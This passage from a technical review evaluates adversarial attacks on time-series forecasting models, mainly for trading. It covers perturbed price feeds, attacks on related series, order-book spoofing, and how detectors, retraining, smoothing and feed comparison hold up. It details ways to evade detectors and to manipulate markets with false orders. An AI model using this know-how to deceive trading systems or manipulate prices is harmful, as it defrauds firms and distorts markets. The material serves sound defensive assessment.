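The 2020 study also reports that perturbations of size 0.016 were enough to cause losses in a trading strategy that buys the shares with the best forecasts and sells those with the worst. But that attack sets its target using the real prices of the following ten days, which no attacker would know. The result therefore shows how fragile the strategy is but does not estimate what an attacker could achieve.

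### Altering only some moments

An attacker might hope to avoid notice by changing only a few records. *INTARG* (Tokgoz, Gungor and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of this on household electricity data. The forecasting model predicts both a single next value and a range for it. The attack alters the data only when that range is unusually wide compared with recent ones, which happens in fewer than 10% of time steps.

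The table gives their results for one of two datasets and expresses perturbation size as a fraction of the data's normal range. F1 combines the share of attacks that a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are real. It runs from zero to one, and a low value is good for the attacker.

| Attack and size | Error, selected moments | Error, no selection | Detector F1, selected moments | Detector F1, no selection |
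|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single step, 0.05 | 0.253 | 0.117 | 0.165 | 0.369 |
| Single step, 0.10 | 0.288 | 0.174 | 0.215 | 0.338 |
| Single step, 0.15 | 0.297 | 0.237 | 0.172 | 0.274 |
| Repeated steps, 0.05 | 0.280 | 0.129 | 0.248 | 0.434 |
| Repeated steps, 0.10 | 0.289 | 0.203 | 0.217 | 0.407 |
| Repeated steps, 0.15 | 0.310 | 0.287 | 0.209 | 0.556 |

The selective attack has a higher error and a lower F1 in every row, but both comparisons are weaker than they look. Tokgoz and colleagues treat a wide range as a sign of high confidence, but it normally indicates uncertainty. Their attack therefore targets the times when the forecast is least reliable, often during peak demand.

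The reported error covers only the attacked moments, with no figure for the same moments without an attack. Error at those moments was probably already high. When the size of the single-step attack tripled, the error without selection doubled, but the error at the selected moments rose by only 17%, as one would expect if much of that error had nothing to do with the attack. A fair test would compare the error under attack with the error at the same moments under no change and under a random change of equal size. Errors at such moments may also do less harm in trading, since a program can be set to ignore forecasts with high uncertainty.

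F1 depends on how common attacks are as well as how good the detector is. A detector that catches half the attacks and raises false alarms on 10% of clean data has an F1 of 0.63 if half the data are altered, but 0.42 if only a tenth are. Tokgoz and colleagues say they compared attacks at similar rates, but they also describe the unselective attack as one that alters every time step. Detection did not always improve as the changes grew. Without selection, the F1 for single-step attacks fell from 0.369 to 0.274.

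An experiment in *Keep the Lights On, Keep the Lengths in Check* (2025), also on energy forecasts, had the opposite result. A sparse attack that altered 40% of the time steps did slightly less damage than a full attack that altered all of them. The detector missed 1.0% of the sparse attacks, compared with 1.9% of the full attacks, because each remaining change had to be larger.

The same is true of a linear model. Suppose 25 returns have equal weights and the attacker shifts each by 0.25 standard deviations. To move the forecast as far by changing only ten returns, the attacker must shift each by 0.625 standard deviations. The sum of squared shifts, which determines how often the joint test raises an alarm, then rises from 1.6 to 3.9. Sparse changes are worthwhile only if the model depends much more on some records than on others.

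Zhang and colleagues found that forecasts were consistently most sensitive to changes in the data points just before the forecast. Those are also the points that someone intercepting a live feed can still alter, so a firm has good reason to apply its strictest checks to the newest prices.

### Smooth changes and overlapping windows

Other attacks try to keep the altered series looking natural. *Fre-CW* (2025) describes a method by Pialla and colleagues that penalises abrupt changes. Suppose the error in the $100 share's price rises smoothly from zero to two cents and falls back to zero over 25 minutes. No return changes by more than about 0.3 cents, whereas raising one price by two cents and lowering the next by two cents would change the return between them by four cents. A check on single returns would almost certainly miss the smooth error, but the error would also barely affect a model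 that uses differences between neighbouring prices, such as the two-price momentum rule.

Shen and Li's method tries to preserve the cosine similarity between the true and altered series, which measures how closely the proportions of two lists of numbers match. This is a poor test for share prices because they vary little relative to their level. Even if an attacker moved every price of the $100 share up or down by a dollar, the similarity would stay at about 0.9999 or higher. In Luszczynski's experiment with a 2% limit, this method added about a third as much error as the same attack without the similarity rule.

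Most of these methods also ignore the overlap between successive windows of a live feed, so they may require 25 different false values for the same minute. Su, Bao and Zhang (2026), in *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting*, require one value per time stamp. Their method sums the gradients from every window that contains a given time stamp, then chooses a single change for that time stamp. In tests on three datasets and four models, it damaged forecasts more than earlier methods held to the same rule.

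That makes the threat more realistic, but each altered value still has to be a compromise between forecasts. A record that should be slightly higher for the 10:00 forecast may need to be lower for the 10:01 forecast. Results from separately altered windows, including those of Nehemya and colleagues, are therefore likely to overstate the damage to a firm that makes a forecast every minute. To measure the effect on such a firm, an assessor should alter one continuous stretch of data and score every forecast made from it.

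### Altering related series

Some forecasting models read several series at once, such as a share, its competitors and an index. In *Robust Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting*, Liu, Park and colleagues (2022) tested whether an attacker could spoil the forecast for one series by altering only the others. They used a model that reads ten series together and measured a loss that rises as the model's probability forecasts get worse.

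On electricity data, altering one of the nine other series raised the loss by 20%, and altering five raised it by 102%. A version of the attack that picks the series partly at random raised the loss by 50% with one series altered and 214% with five. Neither version altered the target series. For a trading firm, a strict check on the $100 share is therefore not enough if the model also uses data on a thinly traded competitor that gets a looser check. Comparing feeds would still expose the change, but only if the firm does so for every series the model uses.

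On traffic data, the same attack sometimes improved the forecasts. The loss fell from 0.228 to 0.219 when the attacker altered one series and to 0.215 with three, then rose to 0.277 with five. The loss may therefore fall before it rises as the attack grows, so a test at one small size could miss the harm a larger attack would do.

Defences were just as uneven. Liu and colleagues trained a model against simulated attacks of this kind. On traffic data, with every series except the two targets altered, this training cut the loss from 0.464 to 0.197. On electricity data, when the partly random attack altered a single series, the loss was higher with the defence (0.494) than without it (0.436).

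### General-purpose forecasting models

A firm may also use a time-series foundation model, which learns from many kinds of data and can forecast a new series without further training. Zhang and colleagues tested six of these models and found that attacks affected them very differently. Averaged over a range of perturbation sizes, the gradient-based attack raised TimesFM's error by 15 to 49 times its original level, depending on the dataset, and UniTS's error by 6% to 146%. Two models of similar accuracy can therefore differ greatly in risk, and a firm would find this out only by attacking both.

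Larger perturbations kept raising the error when the attacker only wanted a wrong forecast. When the attacker wanted a particular forecast, the benefit of larger perturbations levelled off and sometimes reversed, because they overshot the target. Giving the models more history improved their forecasts on unaltered data but also gave the attacker more to alter. Extending the history from 128 to 512 points raised the error more than sevenfold when half of the inputs were altered.

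The eight datasets included data on electricity, weather, traffic and births, but no share prices. The perturbation sizes are also hard to convert to prices, because Zhang and colleagues write the limit as a multiple of the input's variance, so the price change it allows depends on the unit of measurement. For 128 one-minute prices of the $100 share, their smallest limit, a quarter of the variance, would typically be about 3.4 cents if the prices are in dollars but $3.41 if they are in cents. If Zhang and colleagues meant a quarter of the standard deviation, the limit would be about nine cents in either unit. A firm that wants to know how such a model would respond to a two-cent change has to run the test on its own prices.

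## Testing whether a detector recognises crafted inputs

A firm whose forecasting model reacts to two-cent changes may want a detector trained to recognise them. In published tests, detectors ranged from barely better than chance to catching every attack. The tests differed so much that an assessor has to look at how each one worked before comparing the scores.

### How many alarms are real

Suppose that an attacker has altered one window of data in 100,000. A detector catches 90% of altered windows and has a false alarm rate of 1%. In 100,000 windows, it will raise 0.9 real alarms on average and about 1,000 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in 1,000 is real. The general formula is

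$$P(\text{attack}\mid\text{alarm}) = \frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi)\alpha}$$

where π is the share of windows that the attacker has altered, d is the detection rate and α is the false alarm rate. The same detector looks excellent in a test where half the windows are altered.

| Share of windows altered | Real alarms per 100,000 windows | False alarms per 100,000 windows | Share of alarms that are real |
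|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45,000 | 500 | 98.9% |
| 10% | 9,000 | 900 | 90.9% |
| 0.1% | 90 | 999 | 8.3% |
| One in 100,000 | 0.9 | 1,000 | 0.09% |

Nobody knows how often attackers alter trading firms' data, so one in 100,000 is an assumption, but the true share is surely far below 10%.

Ignoring the share of inputs that are crafted is known as the base-rate fallacy, and computer security researchers have made this mistake. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes a detector of malicious computer commands that raised far more false alarms than its developers expected when they ran it on a live stream from many clients. They later traced the problem to the rarity of real attacks. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) reports that most machine-learning detectors of network intrusions still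 had false alarm rates of around one in 100, with rare exceptions near one in 1,000.

The false alarm rate would have to be about one in 111,000 for half the alarms in the example to be real. To show with 95% confidence that a detector's rate is that low, a firm would have to run it on about 333,000 independent untouched windows without an alarm. A firm that checks 500 shares every minute collects that many windows in less than two days, but they are not independent, because shares move together and successive windows overlap. Results from two quiet days also don't show how often the detector would raise false alarms on a turbulent one.

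Repeated alarms are better evidence than a single alarm. If the errors were independent, three alarms in a row would be real 88% of the time in this example. But successive 25-minute windows share 24 of their 25 records, so one odd but genuine price can set off a run of alarms. A firm that relies on repetition should count only alarms from windows that do not overlap.

### Conditions for a fair test

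A fair test uses the data in chronological order. The firm trains the detector on the earliest data, sets the threshold on a later period and measures performance on still later periods, including some turbulent ones. It should leave a gap of at least one window between periods so that no record appears in more than one. It should also fix the false alarm rate in advance and measure it again in the test period, because the two rates often differ.

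The test can contain many more altered windows than the firm would meet in practice. With 400 independent altered windows, an assessor can measure a detection rate of 90% to within about three percentage points, then use the formula above to adjust the result for a realistic share of attacks. The assessor should report the two rates separately, because accuracy and F1 both depend on the mix of altered and untouched windows.

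The test should include types of attack that the detector did not see in training, because it may have learned to recognise the output of one attack program rather than tampering in general. It should also include simple changes, such as an added linear trend or a change of scale. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) recommends comparing complex methods with traditional ones, because complexity adds running time and gives attackers more to exploit. For market data, suitable traditional methods are a price limit, a cumulative-sum test and a comparison with a second feed.

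The last condition is an adaptive attacker, who knows about the detector and shapes the changes to get past it. Detectors tested only against attackers unaware of them have often been overrated. The assessor should measure the damage an adaptive attacker can do unnoticed, as in Urbina and colleagues' water-tank test. Here, that damage is the largest change in the forecast that the attacker can cause while keeping the alarm rate within the firm's allowance.

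### Detectors trained on the attack itself

Nehemya and colleagues gave the defender advantages that no real firm would have. The defender knew the universal perturbation, the windows used to compute it and the share of altered windows in the test, and the attacker could not adjust the attack in response. The researchers added the perturbation to 10% of the windows used to compute it and trained two detectors on the full set. They then tested both detectors on six later weeks of data, again with 10% of the windows altered.

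The first detector used the nearest-neighbour method, which gives a new window the label of the most similar windows in the training data. It failed to detect the altered windows. The second, a neural network, detected more of them but raised so many false alarms that Nehemya and colleagues judged it unreliable. Both performed worse over time, so a firm would have to retrain its detector every few weeks.

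Nehemya and colleagues suggest that a detector has to predict normal market behaviour, which is already hard for the trading program. The small training set may also have made detection harder. They computed the perturbation from 120 windows, and 10% of that is only 12 altered examples.

Noise probably limits any such detector. Suppose that the perturbation shifts each of 25 returns by a quarter of a standard deviation, and that the returns are independent and normally distributed. At a 1% false alarm rate, even the best test, designed for the exact pattern and direction of the shift, catches only about 14% of altered windows. A test that allows for either direction catches about 9%. With 200 altered windows and 1,800 untouched ones, the best test would raise about 28 correct alarms and 18 false ones. More training data would not remove that limit, although combining many windows would.

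Luszczynski trained a convolutional neural network to tell real daily prices from prices altered to steepen the forecast. The network was right 52% of the time for the endpoint-slope attack and 56% for the least-squares attack. He concludes that the attacks can bypass a standard defence. But these accuracy figures don't separate missed attacks from real data wrongly flagged, and the two errors have different consequences for a firm.

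The other published figures indicate how the network's mistakes were split between the two classes. Specificity, the proportion of the "negative" class that a detector labels correctly, was 27.78% for the first attack and 26.40% for the second. Together with the accuracies, these percentages fit a test on 72 real and 72 altered series, one pair for each share in the test set. If so, the network labelled about 75 of the 144 series correctly for the first attack and 81 for the second. About 20 and 19 of these were in the negative class, which leaves 55 and 62 in the other class. Luszczynski also reports Cohen's kappa, a score that is zero for guessing, and its values of 4.17% and 12.50% exactly match an equal split of real and altered series.

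He does not state which class is negative, so the counts have two possible readings.

| Reading | Attack | Altered series flagged | Real series flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Negative" means real | Endpoint slope | 55 of 72 (76%) | 52 of 72 (72%) |
| "Negative" means real | Least-squares slope | 62 of 72 (86%) | 53 of 72 (74%) |
| "Negative" means altered | Endpoint slope | 20 of 72 (28%) | 17 of 72 (24%) |
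| "Negative" means altered | Least-squares slope | 19 of 72 (26%) | 10 of 72 (14%) |

The first reading is more likely, because the detector outputs the likelihood that someone has altered the input, which makes "altered" the positive class. If so, the network caught most of the attacks, but only because it flagged nearly everything. A firm that withheld forecasts after each alarm would lose at least 72% of its forecasts from unaltered inputs and would soon switch the detector off. On the second reading, the firm would keep most of its forecasts, but almost three quarters of the attacks would get through.

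Either way, the network flagged only three more altered series than real ones for the endpoint attack, and nine more for the least-squares attack. The first difference is consistent with chance and the second is borderline. The results also cover only one threshold. A higher threshold would reduce the false alarms in the first reading, but it would probably also lose most of the detections because the classes are so poorly separated.

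The same type of network did much better against price series from a generative model, with accuracy and specificity both at 93%, so both kinds of error were around 7%. Luszczynski explains that the generator produced nearly the same shape every time, a large initial rise and then a steep drop. This gave the network an easy pattern to learn, so the result is weak evidence of how it would perform against a more varied generator. Even this detector would raise about 7,900 false alarms for every correct one if one window in 100,000 were altered.

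### Comparing a model's own forecasts

A detector can also work without examples of attacks. *Keep the Lights On, Keep the Lengths in Check* describes one, called ILID, for time-series language models, general-purpose forecasting models that accept inputs of different lengths. ILID splits the input into shorter series, for example by taking every third value from three different starting points. The model forecasts from each shorter series, and ILID measures how closely the forecasts agree. An attacker computes a perturbation for the full series, so it should affect the shorter ones unevenly and make their forecasts diverge. ILID uses only untouched data to set the threshold for flagging an input.

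Most of the experiments used energy data, but one used daily exchange rates between the US and Australian dollars. The model, TimeLLM, read 168 days of rates and forecast the next 12, and the attack raised its mean error from 0.125 to 0.396. The researchers used the first 100 of 239 windows to set the detection threshold for a false alarm rate of 1%. On the remaining 139, ILID flagged four of the untouched windows and missed four of the altered ones, or 2.9% of each.

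That result is far better than either detector for share prices achieved, but the sample is small. Even if the windows were independent, four errors in 139 would mean the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.8% to 7%. The real uncertainty is greater because the windows must overlap heavily. The data run from 1990 to 2016, which is fewer than 10,000 days, while 239 separate windows of 168 days would need more than 40,000. The attack also more than tripled the forecast error, and a subtler one might be harder to detect.

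ILID's false alarm rate often differed from the rate the researchers had chosen.

| Data and forecasting model | Chosen false alarm rate | Measured false alarm rate | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange rate, TimeLLM | 1.0% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Transformer temperature, TimeLLM | 1.4% | 7.2% | 8.7% |
| Illinois electricity, TimeGPT | 0.7% | 5.2% | 2.2% |
| Illinois electricity, TimesFM | 1.0% | 3.9% | 1.0% |
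| Romanian electricity, TimesFM | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The researchers attribute this to small test samples, but the way they set the threshold also contributes. In the main experiments, they allowed one false alarm in the calibration data by setting the threshold at the second-lowest agreement score. With 100 independent scores, this rule gives an actual false alarm rate of about 2% on average, twice the intended rate, and the rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 5.5%. A firm that wants a false alarm rate of one in 1,000 therefore needs many thousands of untouched windows to set its threshold.

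The researchers also examined the attacks that ILID missed and concluded that about 30% had done no measurable harm, because the forecast error was no higher than without the attack. Their text counts seven harmless attacks out of 24, while the accompanying table lists 21 missed attacks, which would make it a third. (Two of the 21 have identical figures although they come from different datasets, so one may be a copying error.)

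Attacks that a detector misses can do as much damage as the average attack. Across the 21 listed attacks, the average error was 41% higher than on the same windows without an attack, and in one case it tripled. On the Illinois data, the missed attacks raised the error by 64%, almost the same as the 65% for all attacks on that model. They did more damage than the average attack on the transformer data, and clearly less only on the Romanian data. Some attacks fail whether or not a detector is present, so an assessor should compare the damage from missed attacks with the damage from all attacks.

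A trading firm would have to adapt ILID, which compares forecasts of 12 or more future values, because many trading models only forecast whether a price will rise or fall. The firm could compare the scores on which such a model bases its forecasts, but when the model only narrowly favours one direction, its forecasts from the shorter series may differ from the original even on unaltered data. ILID also needs two or more extra forecasts for every window.

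In *Detect, Repair and Audit*, Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) repair suspicious data used in energy forecasts, because discarding it leaves a gap. Their detector combines several kinds of evidence, including how well the model predicts the later part of a window of data from the earlier part. When the detector rejects a window, a second program finds a similar, unaltered window in the same customer's history and uses it to decide how much of the fine variation to filter out. The repair reduced the difference between altered and true inputs by up to 83%.

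The best version of the detector had an F1 above 0.91 for every combination of dataset and attack. A detection rate of 91% and a false alarm rate of 9% would give an F1 of 0.91 if half the windows in a test were altered, but only 0.17 if one in 100 were.

Detection and repair took 8 milliseconds on average and 14.5 at worst. That is negligible for a model that forecasts once a minute, but for one that reads the order book every 10 milliseconds, it would take up most of the interval between readings and sometimes exceed it. The repair may also suit electricity demand better than share prices, because a customer's demand on one Monday resembles demand on earlier Mondays, while past prices are a poor guide to what today's prices should have been.

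### When the attacker targets the detector

ILID varies which values go into the shorter series, which is meant to make it hard to evade. In its developers' tests against attacks that used the forecasting model's gradients, it missed at most 1% of the attacks, with a false alarm rate of 3.9%. But those attackers, who knew the forecasting model, did not try to make the forecasts from the shorter series agree. A steady tilt would be a sensible change to include in a test because it appears in every shortened series and so might shift all the forecasts the same way.

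Anand and colleagues come closer to a proper adaptive test. Their detector uses TimesFM, Google's general-purpose forecasting model, to predict each sensor reading from earlier ones, then checks whether the prediction errors are too large. They compare it with a conventional detector that predicts the readings from the equations of the physical system.

In a simulation of a mass on a spring, the conventional detector had a false alarm rate of 2.8% instead of the intended 0.5%, while the TimesFM detector achieved 0.5%. The researchers then computed an attack to evade the conventional detector. It succeeded, but the TimesFM detector caught it. The same happened in all ten trials on a simulated power network.

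Another attack replayed old readings in a loop. On the spring, the TimesFM detector began raising alarms about 20 steps after the replay started, roughly when the 21-step recording began to repeat. It kept raising them, while the conventional detector raised alarms for only three steps. The delay matters for trading because an attacker who replays 20 minutes of old prices might finish before the alarm.

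These results show that an attack built to pass one detector may fail against another that works differently. But the attacker did not know TimesFM was there, so the results do not show that it is hard to evade. Anand and colleagues therefore ran a further test on the spring with a single sensor, in which the attacker could query the TimesFM detector and tried to evade both detectors. The attack that ignored TimesFM had pushed the system's estimated state off by 0.637, while the one that had to pass both detectors pushed it off by only 0.007, about a ninetieth as much.

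The reduction is striking, but it was measured against a weak attacker. In each of ten trials, the attacker started with the attack designed for the conventional detector and refined it over only 20 rounds of trial and error. TimesFM is public, so a determined attacker could download it and use its gradients. A small result from such a short search may mean that no strong attack exists or that the search did not find one. Anand and colleagues call the experiment preliminary.

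The spring is also far more predictable than a share price. It started one unit from rest, and the sensor noise had a standard deviation of 0.01, so even a small false reading stood out. A two-cent change is hard to detect in one-minute returns, whichever model makes the predictions.

Running two detectors also has drawbacks. If the firm responds to an alarm from either one, the combined false alarm rate can reach 3.3% on the spring data. If it waits until both raise an alarm, there are fewer false alarms, but an attacker only needs to evade one detector.

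### Retraining and smoothing

Adversarial retraining is meant to make the forecasting model less sensitive to attacks, so that nobody has to recognise them. The version that Nehemya and colleagues tried removed about half of the attack's effect but cut accuracy on untouched data from almost 70% to under 60%. Suppose that every correct forecast earns a dollar and every wrong one loses a dollar. A model that is right 70% of the time earns 40 cents per forecast on average, and one that is right 60% of the time earns 20 cents. Even if an attack reduced the original model to guessing and left the retrained one unharmed, the retrained model would earn more only if the attacker controlled the data over half the time.

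The calculation leaves out an attacker who trades against the firm and makes each wrong forecast cost more than a dollar. But Hofweber and colleagues are probably right to doubt that firms would accept a permanent loss of performance to guard against an unlikely attack. They add that training against one kind of attack may not protect a model against others.

Retraining may have smaller drawbacks in other settings. Anand and Pappas report that training electricity models against attacks limited by a detector reduced the error under attack by up to 10%, a modest gain. *Adversarial Training for Deep Hedging in Nonstationary Markets* (2026) tested a related method on models that trade shares to offset the risk of an option. Training against disturbed price paths made the models more robust, though the benefit varied among the five shares tested. The disturbances represented changes in market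 conditions, so the study does not measure protection against false data.

Randomised smoothing changes the input instead of the model's training. The program adds random noise to many copies of the input, runs the model on each and averages the forecasts. Liu and colleagues extended the technique from classification to forecasts of several series at once. Smoothing evens out sharp local jumps in a model's response, but it does nothing for a model whose score is a weighted sum of prices, because the added noise cancels out and leaves the average score unchanged.

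*Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction* (2026) found that smoothing consistently reduced errors in movement predictions under attack, with little or no loss of accuracy on unaltered data. Hofweber and colleagues expect a larger loss in finance, where small price changes can carry information that smoothing would remove. They did not measure this, but the difference is plausible because a share price can change more abruptly than a moving object can change course.

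Averaging prices weakens an attack, but less so if the attacker knows about the averaging. The two-cent attack on the two-price momentum rule changes the rule's score by half a standard deviation. If the firm replaces each close with the average of the latest three, the same attack changes the score by only 0.14 standard deviations. An attacker who knows about the averaging would instead alter the newest price and the one from three minutes earlier, which changes the score by 0.29 standard deviations. Testing only the original attack would therefore show about half the effect that an informed attacker could achieve. Averaging also makes the rule respond to three-minute moves instead of one-minute moves, so it reacts more slowly to news.

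### A second data source

Comparing feeds leaves the forecasting model unchanged, so it doesn't reduce accuracy while the feeds agree. The firm pays for another subscription, and the comparison takes time. Nehemya and colleagues did not test this defence, so its detection and false alarm rates are unknown.

A rough calculation suggests that comparing two feeds could work much better than the trained detectors. Suppose that two unaltered feeds disagree in one minute out of ten, independently from minute to minute, and that an attacker who alters every close in one feed causes a mismatch in nine minutes out of ten. If the firm raises an alarm when at least 12 of the last 25 minutes disagree, it would catch almost every such attack and raise a false alarm in about one in 670,000 unaltered windows. If one window in 100,000 were altered, about 87% of alarms would be real, compared with 0.09% for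 the detector at the start of this section.

The weak point is the assumption that mismatches are independent. Feeds are likely to disagree more often when prices move quickly, so mismatches cluster. If the disagreement rate rises to three minutes out of ten, the false alarm rate of the same rule rises to about 4.4%. The threshold therefore has to vary with how busy the market is, and the size of that adjustment can only be estimated from real data.

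In a simple experiment, a firm could record two feeds for several months, count how often they disagree in calm and turbulent periods, then alter a copy of one feed and count the alarms. It should also test smaller changes and changes to only some minutes, since an adaptive attacker would try both.

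## Attacks made by placing real orders

A trader who wants to change the price a forecasting model receives has to place orders until the market reaches that price, whereas someone who edits a data feed can enter any price for free. Orders tie up money, other traders may fill or react to them, and brokers and exchanges record who sent them. The victim's input check matters less because the data are accurate. The attacker mainly has to get past market surveillance, in which brokers, exchanges and supervisors look for suspicious orders.

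### The cost of moving a price

An attacker can change the data by trading against orders already in the book. Suppose other traders offer 1,000 of the $100 shares at every cent from $100.01 upwards and bid for 1,000 at every cent from $99.99 downwards. Buying the 2,000 cheapest shares on offer costs about $200,000 and raises the ask from $100.01 to $100.03. If the attacker then sells the shares to the two best bids, the average sale price is $99.985 against an average purchase price of $100.015, a total loss of $60 before fees.

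The attacker's lack of control over the price is a bigger obstacle than the money. New offers at $100.01 may appear within milliseconds and undo the change, or other buyers may follow and push the price well past the intended level. Selling the shares also pushes the price down, a second change the attacker may not want. To create a pattern of 25 one-minute price changes, the attacker would have to hit the intended price 25 times in a row.

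The attacker can instead add orders that wait in the book. These cost nothing until somebody fills them, but they tend to fill when the price is moving against the attacker. For example, a buy order below the market price usually fills when sellers push the price down to it, so the attacker buys shares as they lose value.

### A model that reads the order book

Goldblum and colleagues studied waiting orders. They used Nasdaq order-book data for Ford, General Electric and Nvidia from September and October 2019, limited to the first hour of trading each day. For each share they had one month of data, with 16 days for training and four for testing. Each snapshot lists the ten best buying prices and the ten best selling prices, with the number of shares at each. The researchers reduced it to a size-weighted average price:

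$$\text{SWA} = \frac{\sum_{k} p_k s_k}{\sum_{k} s_k}$$

Here p is a price, s is the number of shares at that price, and k indexes the 20 prices in the snapshot. If the book holds 1,000 shares at a bid of $99.99 and 1,000 at an ask of $100.01, the average is $100.00. Adding a buy order for 200 shares at $99.99 lowers the average by about 0.09 cents, although nobody has traded and neither the bid nor the ask has moved.

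A new buy order normally suggests demand, but it lowers this average because buy orders are priced below it. A model that takes supply and demand as separate inputs could react in the opposite way, so the results may not apply to such a model.

The models predicted whether the average would rise, fall or stay within a narrow band over the next ten seconds. The researchers set the band so that each outcome occurred about a third of the time, which means guessing would score 33.3%. For each of the three shares, they trained a linear model, a four-layer neural network and an LSTM, a network that processes its inputs in sequence. The nine models scored between 34.2% and 37.1%.

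Goldblum and colleagues put the standard error of each score at no more than half a percentage point, based on 10,000 test windows. But they drew those windows from four hours of trading, which contain only 1,440 separate ten-second outcomes, so a standard error of about 1.3 points is more realistic. By that measure, only five of the nine models beat guessing by more than two standard errors.

### Computed orders and random orders

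The simulated attacker could add whole numbers of shares at any of the 20 price levels. Goldblum and colleagues measured each attack in three ways. Cost is the loss in the value of the attacker's cash and shares by the end of the minute, excluding fees. Capital required is the total value of the orders placed. Relative size is the number of added shares as a percentage of all the shares in the book.

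The first attack adjusted the orders step by step until the model's prediction was wrong or the orders exceeded $100,000. For comparison, the researchers placed random orders worth more than $2 million. The table averages capital and relative size over successful computed attacks only.

| Share and model | Accuracy without attack | Change with random orders | Change with computed orders | Capital required | Relative size |
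|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ford, linear | 34.7% | −0.3 points | −18.0 points | $26,808 | 0.4% |
| Ford, four-layer network | 36.6% | −3.4 | −29.3 | $24,055 | 0.4% |
| Ford, LSTM | 36.4% | −0.9 | −14.6 | $10,340 | under 0.1% |
| General Electric, linear | 36.4% | −1.4 | −16.9 | $34,513 | 0.6% |
| General Electric, four-layer network | 36.9% | −3.2 | −27.0 | $23,853 | 0.4% |
| General Electric, LSTM | 35.7% | −2.6 | −15.1 | $12,580 | under 0.1% |
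| Nvidia, linear | 34.2% | +3.3 | −5.2 | $53,805 | 2.5% |
| Nvidia, four-layer network | 35.7% | −1.3 | −8.1 | $49,556 | 2.4% |
| Nvidia, LSTM | 37.1% | −1.2 | −1.6 | $5,327 | under 0.1% |

On Ford's four-layer network, the random orders used more than 80 times as much capital as the computed ones but did about an eighth of the damage. Goldblum and colleagues conclude that the models are robust to noise but not to carefully chosen orders.

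The random orders did more harm than that conclusion suggests. They cut the same model's accuracy from 36.6% to 33.1%, which is no better than guessing, and a trading firm earns its profit from those few points above chance. Such orders would hardly be stealthy, though, because $2 million of Ford orders would equal about a third of the visible book if relative size grows in proportion to capital.

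The computed orders reduced the Ford network's accuracy to 7%, far worse than guessing. The attacker could do this only because it knew the correct answer, saw the whole minute before placing the first order and had the model's weights. The result measures how sensitive the model is, and no real trader could reproduce it.

The average cost was under $1 because few orders filled within a minute and prices rose about as often as they fell. Individual losses can still be much larger than the average. If all $24,000 of orders filled and the price then moved by 0.1%, the attacker would gain or lose $24.

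Nvidia was hard to attack because the attacker could change its average only in coarse steps. It cost about $180 a share, compared with Ford's $9, and had roughly a fifth of the trading volume, so rounding the computed orders to whole shares removed their fine adjustments. Goldblum and colleagues suspect that forecasts for such shares are more robust in general, but the difficulty may come from their method. A program that searched directly among whole numbers of shares might do better, and a crude order has more effect in a thin order book.

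An assessor who ran only the step-by-step attack would also have wrongly chosen the LSTM as the safest model. The LSTMs lost the least accuracy under that attack, but on Ford's data the LSTM was the easiest model to mislead with orders computed on another model. The researchers think the LSTM's gradients gave the step-by-step attacker poor directions.

### Smaller orders and fewer successes

To remove some of the unrealistic advantages, Goldblum and colleagues computed universal patterns of orders on past data, each meant to produce a chosen forecast. They also tested each pattern on models other than the one used to compute it. They counted an attack as successful if the model's forecast had been correct and the attack changed it to the one the attacker chose.

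| Model attacked (Ford) | Pattern computed on the linear model | Pattern computed on the four-layer network |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 9.5% | 11.9% |
| Four-layer network | 23.8% | 36.1% |
| LSTM | 31.2% | 40.5% |

These patterns made up about 1% of the order book. All the models were trained on the same Ford data, which probably helped the patterns transfer between them.

One comparison measures the trade-off between stealth and success. A pattern of orders computed with no limit on size made up 3.8% of the order book and succeeded in 157 of 341 cases. When the researchers penalised size, the new pattern made up 0.9% of the book and succeeded in 123 cases. The orders were 76% smaller but succeeded only 22% less often, so most of the removed orders had contributed little.

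That trade-off favors the attacker only if smaller orders are harder to notice. Nobody tested either pattern against a surveillance system, and a repeated sequence might stand out at any size. The researchers also report no test with random orders of equal size. The models were barely better than guessing, so many of the 341 correct forecasts were probably lucky, and other changes might have flipped some of them too. The count also excludes forecasts that were already wrong, although an attacker who wants the firm to sell would want to change those as well.

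### When other traders react

Goldblum and colleagues simulate the attack by adding orders to recorded trading from 2019, so the other traders don't react to them. An added order stays in the book until any trade takes place at its price, and then counts as completely filled. On a real exchange, an order at the back of a long queue can remain unfilled through many trades at its price. The simulation may therefore remove orders too early, which understates how long they affect the data and overstates how often they fill.

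The lack of reaction from other traders is a more serious gap. They may follow the apparent demand and strengthen the attack, trade against it and leave the attacker with unwanted shares, or change their own orders so that the model receives a different order book from the one the attacker expected.

Wang and Wellman (2020), in *Market Manipulation*, used a simulated market in which traders do react, estimating a share's value partly from the orders they see. A manipulator buys, places large buy orders it does not want filled, and sells after the price has risen. In one example, the manipulator sold a share at 100,102, about 0.06% above the 100,044 in an otherwise identical market without the false orders.

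The simulation supports the idea that visible orders influence other traders, but it overstates how reliably they do so, because Wang and Wellman kept only 10,944 of 30,000 runs. They excluded runs in which the manipulator failed to trade at the start or moved the price by less than ten ticks in the intended direction.

The researchers then trained a detector to distinguish manipulation from the orders of a market maker, a trader who continually offers both to buy and to sell. A second program altered the manipulator's orders to evade the detector while changing them as little as possible. The researchers retrained the detector on the altered orders and repeated the process. In the table, a price effect of 1 equals that of the original manipulation.

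| Orders | Price effect | Average payoff | Caught by the existing detector | Caught after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original manipulation | 1 | 411 | – | 100% |
| First alteration | 0.50 | 362 | 0.6% | 100% |
| Second alteration | 0.30 | 310 | 0% | 100% |
| Third alteration | 0.22 | 303 | 0% | 100% |
| Same buying and selling, no false orders | 0 | 324 | – | – |
| Market maker | 0.15 | 121 | – | – |

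Altering the manipulation to avoid the first detector halved its effect on the price, and by the third round that effect was little greater than an ordinary market maker's. After the second alteration, the manipulator earned slightly less than a trader who bought and sold in the same way without false orders.

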